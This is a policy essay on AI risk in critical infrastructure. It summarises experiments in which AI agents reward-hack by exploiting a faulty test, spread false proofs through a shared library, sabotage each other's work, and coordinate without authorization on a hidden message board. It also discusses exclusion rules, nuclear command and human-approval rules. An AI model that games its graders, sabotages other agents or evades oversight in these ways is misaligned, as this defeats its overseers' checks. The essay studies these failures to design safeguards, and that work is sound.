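*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how failures spread among AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial AI models. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it.

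When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then had the cheat in their record still cheated. The rejected code had shown them a method that passed the test.

Some agents cheated without learning it from others. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Only the teams had been told that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. When given the same sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. This was a common-mode failure, in which one badly chosen sentence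 affected many agents at once.

The later cheating spread from agent to agent by imitation. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and could still submit honest code after a teammate cheated. Agents based on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they could see an accepted cheat. By contrast, a pump that has lost its water supply cannot keep pumping. The experiments therefore show a form of interactive complexity, in that a shared record can carry failures in ways its designers did not intend, but they do not show that the agents were tightly coupled.

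Vaid also found several ways to slow the spread, including warnings from honest agents. In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the work of six neighbors, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after one teammate had cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated in that case.

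Switching to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had worked with an accepted cheat in view cheated on their next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore be an easy way to stop a failure from spreading, at least in programming, the only kind of work Vaid tested.

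An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to tight coupling. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library, to which the platform automatically added every accepted proof. The group had genuinely solved 37 problems when one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The group then falsely cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the proofs from spreading.

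The failure moved quickly, and the platform had no safeguard to interrupt it. The agents also shared a flaw, because the same program graded all their work. But both weaknesses came from the platform's design. Its designers could have held new proofs for a day before adding them to the library, or let agents remove a proof they had shown to be false. Either change would have restored some slack without limiting what the agents could do in their own work.

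Ma and colleagues studied failures that involve no cheating. In one of their simulated businesses, five agents with different customer service roles could each compensate a customer up to a limit. Each payment might be within the agent's own limit while the total exceeded the company's cap. They found recurring failures of this general kind, in which locally reasonable actions broke a rule of the whole organization. This is close to Perrow's idea, because the system can fail even when every part does what it is supposed to do. But this failure is not very hard to foresee, and a running total of payments would prevent it. It is also not tightly coupled, because the company has time to notice the problem and change the procedure.

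The same researchers used AI to find and fix such problems. One agent examined the record of a simulated workflow and identified where the failure arose. A second changed the workflow's controls, a third reviewed the change, and the researchers then ran the simulation again. Maas wondered in 2018 whether later AI systems might recognize "signatures of failure" in other AI systems, and this work is a step in that direction. Because the method works on a completed record, a power company could use it to improve procedures between emergencies, but would need something much faster to stop a failure that was already spreading.

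In the experiments on cheating, one agent's failure made another more likely to fail but did not directly damage its work. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents did damage each other's work. The company gave them slightly different goals, such as converting the same code into different programming languages, and had them work on it together. They often escalated to extreme actions, including sabotage. The agents depended on a single workspace, where one could undo another's work, so imitation cannot explain this result. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have removed much of that dependence.

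Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes failures that spread from agent to agent from failures that a shared environment causes in many agents. In 2026, groups of agents at AI companies coordinated without authorization during tests. Some cited other agents' behavior as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents based on the same model, in the same situation, might have misbehaved without any contact. Vaid could separate these explanations by giving some agents an empty record, but nobody can do that with an incident that has already happened.

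None of these experiments put agents in charge of a physical process that could not be paused. For power grids and similar systems, researchers have relied more on scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart grid in which agents that trade electricity all react in the same way and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Engineers can use such scenarios to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how likely the failures are.

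### The fictional "Great Agentic Cascade"

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay republished on the website Schneier on Security, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug and ends with hundreds of deaths. The essay acknowledges that experts could dispute the details. The scenario is still a useful test of the second premise, because some of its steps depend on AI much more than others.

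The essay's story starts with a bug at a company that manages traffic for many of the world's largest internet services. This step doesn't require AI, and the essay compares it to real internet outages in October and November 2025. Many services depend on one provider, so they fail together when it fails.

AI agents at the affected companies then rent servers from other cloud providers. Having a substitute normally loosens coupling, and this would be a sensible response for a single company. The danger is that thousands of companies do it at once and overwhelm the same few providers. Ordinary software can also switch to a backup automatically, so AI is not essential here either. But agents that can find and rent new servers by themselves would let many more companies switch without preparing in advance.

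At the other cloud providers, AI agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down service for existing ones. This link in the chain best fits Perrow's theory, because the agents on each side respond reasonably to what they can observe but can't see why the other side is acting as it is. Indirect readings similarly misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Requiring a person to confirm an attack before the provider locks out customers might break the chain, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

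The next link is weaker. In it, companies switch to servers on their own premises, and the extra demand for electricity leads AI agents at power utilities to impose rolling blackouts. Moving computing work between buildings need not increase total demand by much, and utilities keep spare capacity for sudden changes. A local surge could still cause trouble, but it would cause widespread blackouts only if the utilities were short of reserves and had given their agents the authority to cut off customers.

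Stopping is a safe response when one self-driving car loses its connection. But if millions of cars rely on the same connection and it fails, they all pull over at once and block ambulances and fire trucks. This is another common-mode failure, and it can happen without the cars interacting. Manufacturers could prevent much of the harm by making sure that cars can reach a side street or parking lot without a connection.

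Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents try to profit from the turmoil, and their strategies interact so wildly that the authorities have to temporarily close all markets. This part of the story is plausible because automated traders already react to one another at great speed. The closure also shows that people in the story can still stop one part of the cascade, even if they act late.

The whole chain is much less likely than any one of its links. If each of the five links after the original bug independently had an even chance of occurring, the chance of all five occurring would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But a highly connected economy has many other possible chains. With 100 independent chains, each as likely as this one, the chance of at least one being completed would be 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. These probabilities are invented, and real chains would share many links,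 but the calculation shows why an unlikely link in one chain does not make cascades unlikely in general.

Better estimates would require testing how agents from different organizations behave together. The essay proposes that AI companies test how their models interact and publish the results, and that governments encourage or require them to do so. Cloud providers could test the third link first by simulating a sudden rush of legitimate customers and recording how often their own agents treat it as an attack.

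## Keeping AI out of critical functions

AI's effect on complexity and coupling depends on how people use it, so a rule that keeps AI out of critical functions has to specify which functions it protects and what kind of connection to them it forbids. A rule that didn't specify the functions would cover even the spell checker in a power company's office. If it didn't specify the kind of connection, it would treat AI used to study last year's outages the same as AI that opens switches on the grid.

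### Tests for a critical function

A function is critical if interrupting it would "quickly" endanger "many" lives or disable other services, but those words are too vague for regulators to enforce. Four tests make them more precise.

One test of whether a function is critical is how quickly its failure could cause serious damage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for large power grids, already applies its cybersecurity standards to equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. Utilities must apply this test as if they had no backups, so having a spare doesn't exempt equipment from the standards. This is sensible because a common-mode failure would disable the spare too.

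A function is also more critical when more services depend on it. Water pumps, hospitals, telephone networks and payment systems all need electricity, while almost nothing depends on a city's parking meters. Whether the harm can be reversed matters too, because restoring power after a day does not bring back a patient who died when a ventilator stopped.

The remaining test is whether the function can run without the AI, and for how long. A function can come to depend on the AI without anyone deciding that it should. Control room operators might start using a program as a convenience and find five years later that nobody remembers the old procedure. Managers can check by switching the program off for a shift.

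The tests can conflict for the same service. For example, a failure in a payment system spreads fast and affects many other services, but people can reverse much of the damage. Legislators would still have to choose thresholds. They could reasonably use speed, dependent services and reversibility to decide whether a function is critical, and then use the switch-off test to decide whether it depends too heavily on AI.

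### Four depths of integration

An AI system can be connected to a function at four depths, which differ mainly in what happens when the AI stops or makes a mistake.

| Depth | Example on a power grid | If the AI stops | If the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | Engineers use AI to study past outages | The study is late | Engineers may learn the wrong lesson |
| Advice to operators | AI recommends opening a switch, and staff decide | Staff decide without it | Staff may catch the error |
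| Control with a fallback | AI opens switches, but staff or simpler software can take over | The fallback takes over | Damage continues until someone notices and takes over |
| Control without a fallback | AI opens switches, and nothing else can do so in time | The function fails | Nobody can remove the AI and keep the power on |

A fallback is useful only if it works fast enough. Suppose an overloaded power line will fail after 15 minutes. If staff need 5 minutes to notice that the AI has made a mistake and 8 more to take over, they have 2 minutes to spare. If they stop practicing and the takeover slows to 12 minutes, they will be 2 minutes late. The AI then controls the line without a usable fallback, even though the equipment is the same.

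### Arguments for exclusion

Keeping AI out of critical functions limits the worst harm that AI can add. For example, if an AI system only studies a power grid's past outages, its errors cannot open a switch on the grid. The grid can still fail in every way it could before. The argument for exclusion is strongest for functions whose failure could do enormous harm.

Exclusion also works even if nobody can predict how the AI will fail. An approval rule requires someone to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval, and a speed limit requires someone to decide how fast is too fast. A switch that the AI cannot reach is safe from all the AI's errors, including those nobody has imagined. But the people who write the exclusion rule must know every route by which the AI could reach the switch, and they must be right that the system is at least as safe without AI. If tired operators miss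 an overload that an AI system would have caught, the exclusion has contributed to any blackout that follows.

The third argument is that dependence on AI is hard to undo. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposed that companies not deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure. The proposal was mainly meant to address "rogue AIs" that pursue goals against people's interests. The same rule would help with normal accidents, because operators may need to switch off a system whether or not it has goals of its own.

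The researchers expect dependence on AI to grow gradually. Once power grids or the internet rely on AI, many people may oppose an easy way to deactivate it, because an off switch makes the service less reliable. The infrastructure may also become so complicated that only AI can run it. The researchers present this as a likely result of competition and have not measured it, but the loss of manual skills makes it plausible.

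The same paper calls for an international off-switch that would let countries rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world. Keeping AI out of infrastructure would make that switch more useful. If turning off the AI also shut down hospitals and water pumps, governments would hesitate to use the switch in the emergency they built it for.

Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI out of high-risk settings until its safety "has been conclusively demonstrated." A shorter version of their advice, the Center for AI Safety's *ai risk*, similarly opposes letting AI oversee critical infrastructure "unless proven safe," but omits the disruption that shutting a system down would cause. Proving an AI system safe would not reduce that disruption, so anyone worried about dependence should want a fallback even for a system with a perfect record.

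Safety would also be very hard to prove from experience alone. To be 95 percent confident that a system causes fewer than one serious accident in 1,000 years of operation, a regulator would need to see about 3,000 years of operation without one. Even if a hundred grids used the same system, that would take 30 years, and the developer would probably replace the system long before then. Unless regulators accepted other evidence, such as engineering analysis and tests of the fallback, the ban would in practice be permanent.

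The phrase "extremely costly" also needs a clearer meaning. Shutting down a power grid is extremely costly whether or not it uses AI, so the phrase should refer to the cost of removing the AI while keeping the grid running. That cost depends on the fallback. Under this reading, the 2023 proposal rules out AI control only when there is no working fallback, and it allows offline analysis and advice.

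### What official rules require

Government guidance comes close to that reading. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power lines.

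The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. "Almost certainly" makes this weaker than a ban. By safety the agencies mean physical safety, so the advice would apply to a language model deciding when to shut down an overheating boiler, but not to one drafting the boiler's maintenance schedule.

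CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They accept AI control only if there is a fallback, and want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to do so.

They also recommend that, before installing AI, owners ask whether an established technology would meet the need instead. Owners who do use AI should preferably send data out of the control network to a separate system that has no lasting access back in. A power company could then use AI to predict when a generator will fail without giving the AI any way to operate it. When announcing the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarized the general rule as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

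The guidance also lends some support to the second premise of the case for restriction. The agencies expect that adding AI will usually make the whole system more complex, and they list cascading failures from "tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects. They offer no measurements, so this is expert judgment. Utilities are also not required to follow the guidance.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, regulates AI in critical infrastructure but does not ban it. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not the control of power or water. It classes AI as "high-risk" when used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies may sell such systems if they manage the risks, keep records, meet standards of accuracy and security, and design them so that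 people can oversee and stop them.

The term "safety component" may leave a gap. The Act's introductory text describes these components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. An AI system that ran the water supply might therefore not count, because the supply could not run without it. The Act's formal definition would probably close this gap, because it also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Under the original Act, these duties would apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

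Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which mainly protects the right to own and use computing resources, requires less. A company that deploys AI to control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognized standards. It may do so after deployment, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law therefore doesn't limit how deeply companies can integrate AI into critical infrastructure. California's SB 833, a bill on human oversight of AI in infrastructure, addresses autonomy instead.

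Older rules for particular industries sometimes restrict AI more, though they weren't written with AI in mind. US regulations forbid nuclear plant owners from letting anyone but a licensed operator manipulate a reactor's controls. The rule allows automatic shutdown systems like the one that worked at Three Mile Island, but it would hinder replacing the operators with an AI agent. NERC similarly requires grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified people. Both rules keep trained people on duty, which is necessary for a manual fallback, but they don't prevent those people from relying on an AI system's advice.

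### Nuclear command

The case for excluding AI is strongest for nuclear command, the system through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. A long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour, nobody can recall it, and a nuclear war would disable almost every other service. Nuclear command also ran for decades without machine learning, so a state that keeps AI out of launch decisions gives up no existing capability.

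In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand that control to AI. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Sullivan called human control "a good place to start." The agreement was modest because it recorded what both countries were already doing, but a leader who later wanted to automate launches would have to abandon a public commitment.

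The understanding that followed talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and less clear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said the agreement covered "major military actions." These commitments are very different, because a drone's choice of target is a military decision, but an army might not consider it a major action.

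*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi publicly called for keeping AI under human control, but that phrase could cover anything from missiles to chatbots. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

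China and the US made more practical progress in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working channel could help leaders clear up a false alarm even if they never define human control.

A ban on AI launch decisions would still allow AI in early warning, where computers use satellite and radar data to detect an attack. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that many countries have already automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. Most of that automation follows hand-written rules rather than learning from data. Horowitz and his colleagues think well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.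 But automation could also make warning systems harder to understand and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Automation bias could mislead a leader about how likely an attack is. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and an AI system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. False alarms are about 100 times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. A president who had heard that the system was right on 99.99 percent of days might think an attack was almost certain. In a severe crisis, with the chance of attack at one in 1,000, the same alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time. Judging the alarm therefore requires knowledge of the political situation, which the sensors do not provide.

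The president in this example would keep full control of the launch decision, but most of what the president knew about the attack would come from the AI. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* recognized part of this problem. It promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Informing that decision includes early warning, but an officer who only passed on the AI's conclusion might satisfy the promise.

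Excluding AI from early warning altogether would give up the extra time that Horowitz and colleagues hope for. A narrower rule might keep much of that benefit by letting AI analyze the data but requiring at least one set of sensor readings to reach people without passing through it. In the 1979 false alarm, a training tape made computers report a Soviet attack, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. If an AI system merged all the readings into one assessment, officers might be unable to make that check.

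Exclusion may also be hardest to maintain in the states where it matters most. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the most interested in risky automation. Better AI for finding submarines and mobile missiles could increase that doubt, and a ban limited to launch decisions would not cover such systems.

### Hard cases

Most uses of AI in infrastructure are harder to classify than a missile launch. For example, power companies forecast demand to schedule enough generation for the next day. A forecasting program operates no equipment. If it is wrong, operators notice demand departing from the forecast and call on reserve power stations. This looks like advice with a large safety margin, and banning it would do little good.

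But the company may not keep that margin. Suppose forecasts are sometimes wrong by 4 percent, and the company keeps reserves of 5 percent. A new AI system usually keeps the error below 2 percent, so the company saves money by cutting reserves to 3 percent. If unusual weather then pushes the AI's error back up to 4 percent, the company runs short of power. Cutting reserves has made the grid more tightly coupled, even though the AI only gives advice. Regulators could let companies use the AI forecast but require reserves large enough for the older method. This would prevent the shortage, but consumers would lose some of the savings.

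A second hard case is an AI system that only advises but that operators always follow. Although a person formally makes every decision, the AI may in effect control the grid, and the operator may add only a short delay. A perfect acceptance rate does not prove this, because the advice may have been right each time. To find out, managers could test operators in a simulator with some deliberately wrong recommendations. Operators who reject most of these are still making decisions. If they accept most of them, regulators should treat the AI as controlling the equipment and require a fallback that does not depend on operators spotting its errors.

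General office AI is the hardest of the three to deal with, because it may have no connection to the control room. CISA and its partners say that language models usually work in business networks, where they raise fewer safety concerns. But a utility also needs its business systems. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and many filling stations ran out of fuel.

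A utility might similarly come to depend on one AI service to schedule repair crews, order spare parts and answer emergency calls. Employees could do this work by hand, more slowly, if the service failed on a calm day, but if it failed after a storm, crews might not know where to go and the blackout would last longer. Neighboring utilities that used the same service might be unable to help one another. Keeping AI out of the control room would not prevent this. Banning it from the offices as well would be drastic, since the danger comes from losing the service, not from anything the AI does to the grid. The utility could instead keep a current list of crews and parts outside the AI service and practice working from that list.

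### Defining and enforcing exclusion

These cases suggest that a ban defined by technology would cover the wrong systems. The agencies behind the 2025 guidance count simple rule-based automation and some automatic safety systems as AI, so banning all of it from safety functions could remove devices that prevent accidents. Limiting the ban to machine learning would spare those devices, but the agencies note that critical infrastructure has used machine learning for many years. A ban on language models alone would be easier to define but would miss other opaque systems.

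A rule based on how deeply a function depends on software avoids some of these problems. For example, a regulator could require every critical function to keep running at an acceptable level for a week with a given piece of software switched off. Nobody would then have to decide whether the software counted as AI. The rule would also cover forecasting programs and office services, which a ban on AI in the control room would miss.

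Enforcing these restrictions starts with finding the AI, which may be difficult. Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, and some of it needs an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise utilities to demand a list of each product's software components, details of any AI features, and the ability to disable those features. A small water company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, so a legal requirement on suppliers would help it more than advice does.

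Inspectors could then watch the utility run with the AI switched off. They would not need to understand the model to see whether staff could do the work. A drill on a quiet day would be weak evidence of how staff would cope in a storm, so some drills would have to simulate emergencies. Drills also take staff time, and doing them on live equipment carries some risk.

Companies have a financial reason not to keep people trained as a fallback for work that AI normally does. The training costs money every year, while the benefit may not appear for decades, and a company that pays for it can lose business to one that does not. A rule that applies to every competitor would reduce this disadvantage, while voluntary guidance does not. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument for safety regulation in general.

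Enforcement is harder between states. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect the software in their warning and launch systems, and either could add AI after an inspection. Each could still show the other some evidence of human control, such as the procedures its launch crews must follow. This evidence would be far from proof, but a state that doesn't want to automate launches has little reason to cheat.

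Within a country, timing may be the main problem. A utility that fails a switch-off drill already depends on the AI, so ordering it to remove the AI immediately could cause the interruption the rule is meant to prevent. The regulator would have to allow time to retrain staff and restore older equipment, and the public would remain at risk in the meantime. Testing the fallback before the AI takes control, and regularly afterward, would make such dependence less likely.

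## Limiting what AI may do without human approval

An operator that uses AI in a critical function has to decide what the AI may do by itself, even if staff could run the function without it. "Autonomous" and "supervised" are too coarse as categories, because an agent that can safely schedule repairs alone may be unsafe to trust with a city's power supply. It is more useful to treat autonomy as a set of permissions, one for each kind of action.

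### Permissions for different actions

Permissions can depend on whether staff could undo an action and on how many people or services it would affect. A power company might sort the actions of a control room agent like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | What it affects | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor data | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Act alone |
| Open a switch on a line that has a working backup | Yes, in minutes | A few streets | Act alone, with review afterward |
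| Shift current from one region to another | Usually, unless other lines overload first | Two regions | Act after a delay unless a person objects |
| Cut power to a district | Yes, but some of the harm is permanent | Tens of thousands of people | Act only with approval |
| Change the settings that protect large transformers | Yes, unless a transformer burns out first | A whole city | Act only with two people's approval |

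Permissions also need to limit the total effect of the actions they allow. An agent allowed to open any single switch could black out a city by opening fifty. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, customer service agents similarly broke a company's cap with payments that were each within the rules. The right permission can also change with conditions. Opening a switch may be harmless on a mild evening but dangerous in a storm, when neighboring lines have no spare capacity.

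### Approval, veto and review

When an AI needs approval before acting, an arrangement also called a human in the loop, it can't act until a person agrees. This adds as much slack as the process can tolerate, and the AI does nothing if the person is absent or confused. But doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, the approval rule would cause an outage if an overloaded power line were going to fail in 15 minutes and the approver took 20 to agree to the fix.

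With a veto, also called a human on the loop, the AI's action goes ahead unless a person objects. The slack is the delay before the action, during which the person must notice the proposal, understand it and object. If those steps take two, three and one minutes, a five-minute delay is a minute too short. If the person isn't paying attention, the action goes ahead, whereas an action that required approval would wait. If there is no delay, the person can only interrupt or reverse what the AI has started.

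Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterward gives no extra time to catch the first error, but it can stop the error from recurring. If an agent makes the same mistake once a day and a supervisor checks its work weekly, the mistake may occur seven times before anyone corrects it. That may be tolerable when the agent issues small refunds, but not when it changes the settings of electrical transformers.

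The EU AI Act requires human oversight but mostly lets companies choose among these arrangements. For some actions they have little choice. For example, nobody can approve each order in markets where programs trade within milliseconds.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, propose ruling out only the highest level of autonomy. They rank agents by how much control the AI model has over the program it runs in. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote, selects which tools to use and how, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints."

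The researchers reviewed research, surveys and products, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. For security, they explain that at lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might find a route the developers didn't foresee. The researchers also warn that operations that seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways, which is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident.

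They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although their own analysis suggests that agents become more useful and sometimes more efficient as autonomy increases. They could reply that agents with some human control provide most of these benefits. But they don't measure how much benefit or risk each level of autonomy adds, so the paper cannot show that full autonomy is the level to forbid.

The scale also measures an agent's control over a program rather than its power over equipment. An agent restricted to tools that its developers wrote could do enormous harm if one of the tools opens a dam's floodgates, far more than an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, but by this definition they are not fully autonomous as long as their constraints hold. The paper's most useful recommendation is therefore to set limits that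 the agent cannot rewrite.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in support of human control. US computers had indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems, much as officers had in 1979. An approver who sees only the AI's account of a situation cannot make that comparison.

### California's approval bill

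SB 833, a California bill introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have required human approval when state agencies use AI or automated decision systems to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 833*, lists sectors including dams, energy, water, health care and financial services. By July 1, 2026, each agency would have needed a person to monitor the system in real time, and to review and approve any plan or action the system proposed before it was carried out.

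Each agency would also have had to put at least one employee in charge of this oversight. That employee would have taken annual training in AI safety and assessed the system every year, including for risks of mass casualties or of property damage above $500,000. One employee could not have done the monitoring alone, because covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

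The bill had a large exception. If oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to an AI system's operation, the agency would have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Approval disrupts fast systems the most, so agencies could have claimed the exception most easily where errors spread fastest. An earlier version of the exception covered only existing systems that an immediate pause would destabilize.

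The agency's own staff would have decided whether the exception applied. They would have sent a summary of their annual assessment to the state's Department of Technology, but the public would have had no right to see it. The bill also left out private companies, so it would have covered the state's own water projects but not Pacific Gas and Electric, which supplies power to much of northern California.

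McNerney's first version went further, declaring an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. Legislators replaced this with the approval rule. They also added a duty to report AI incidents, which was the main concern of the bill's industry opponents, but later dropped it, partly because it might have conflicted with other bills.

The state Senate passed SB 833 without opposition, by 37–0 according to the Assembly committee and 36–0 according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. But an Assembly committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, six weeks after its deadline for agencies to comply, so it did not become law in that legislative session.

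### Utah's prescribing pilots

A Utah pilot starts with close physician review of an AI's prescriptions and then loosens it. The pilot began in October 2026 and lets AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

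The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and relaxes some state rules for the company. It states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive.

These numbers of patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a physician found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Tests of this size may be good enough for acne creams, since most bad reactions end when the patient stops using the product, but they would be far too weak for an agent that could black out a city.

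An earlier Utah pilot covers more serious conditions. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic illnesses such as diabetes and hypertension. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10 percent at random. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, every 10,000 renewals at that later stage would include about ten dangerous ones, and on average physicians would check one of them and leave nine unchecked.

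The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the Office of AI Policy refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the platform was operating safely and noting that licensed physicians still oversaw that phase. But physicians' oversight in one phase cannot show that the next phase will be safe with less oversight.

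The state has continued to expand the program. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that three new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review. However, prescriptions for different patients are loosely coupled, because a bad prescription for one patient does not cause a bad one for the next. A flaw in the model could still affect many patients in the same way, but random checks are good at finding errors that recur often.

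### Amazon's code reviews

Amazon tightened its approval rules after its retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to NDTV, which relayed a Business Insider report on internal documents, the company then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it in an approval tool. An automated system also enforced the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called these measures "controlled friction."

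Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to the outages. The Financial Times reported that an internal meeting document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI.

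The two-person rule is compatible with Amazon's denial, because it applied to changes in the chosen systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. The conflict is over whether there was also a separate rule for AI-assisted work, which the published accounts do not settle.

NDTV reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on March 5 after someone deployed a change without using the formal approval process. This was the costliest outage, and it is a good reason to enforce approval for everyone, but it reveals little about AI. The incident that did involve AI casts more doubt on approval rules. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so the error reached the website even though a person could have stopped it.

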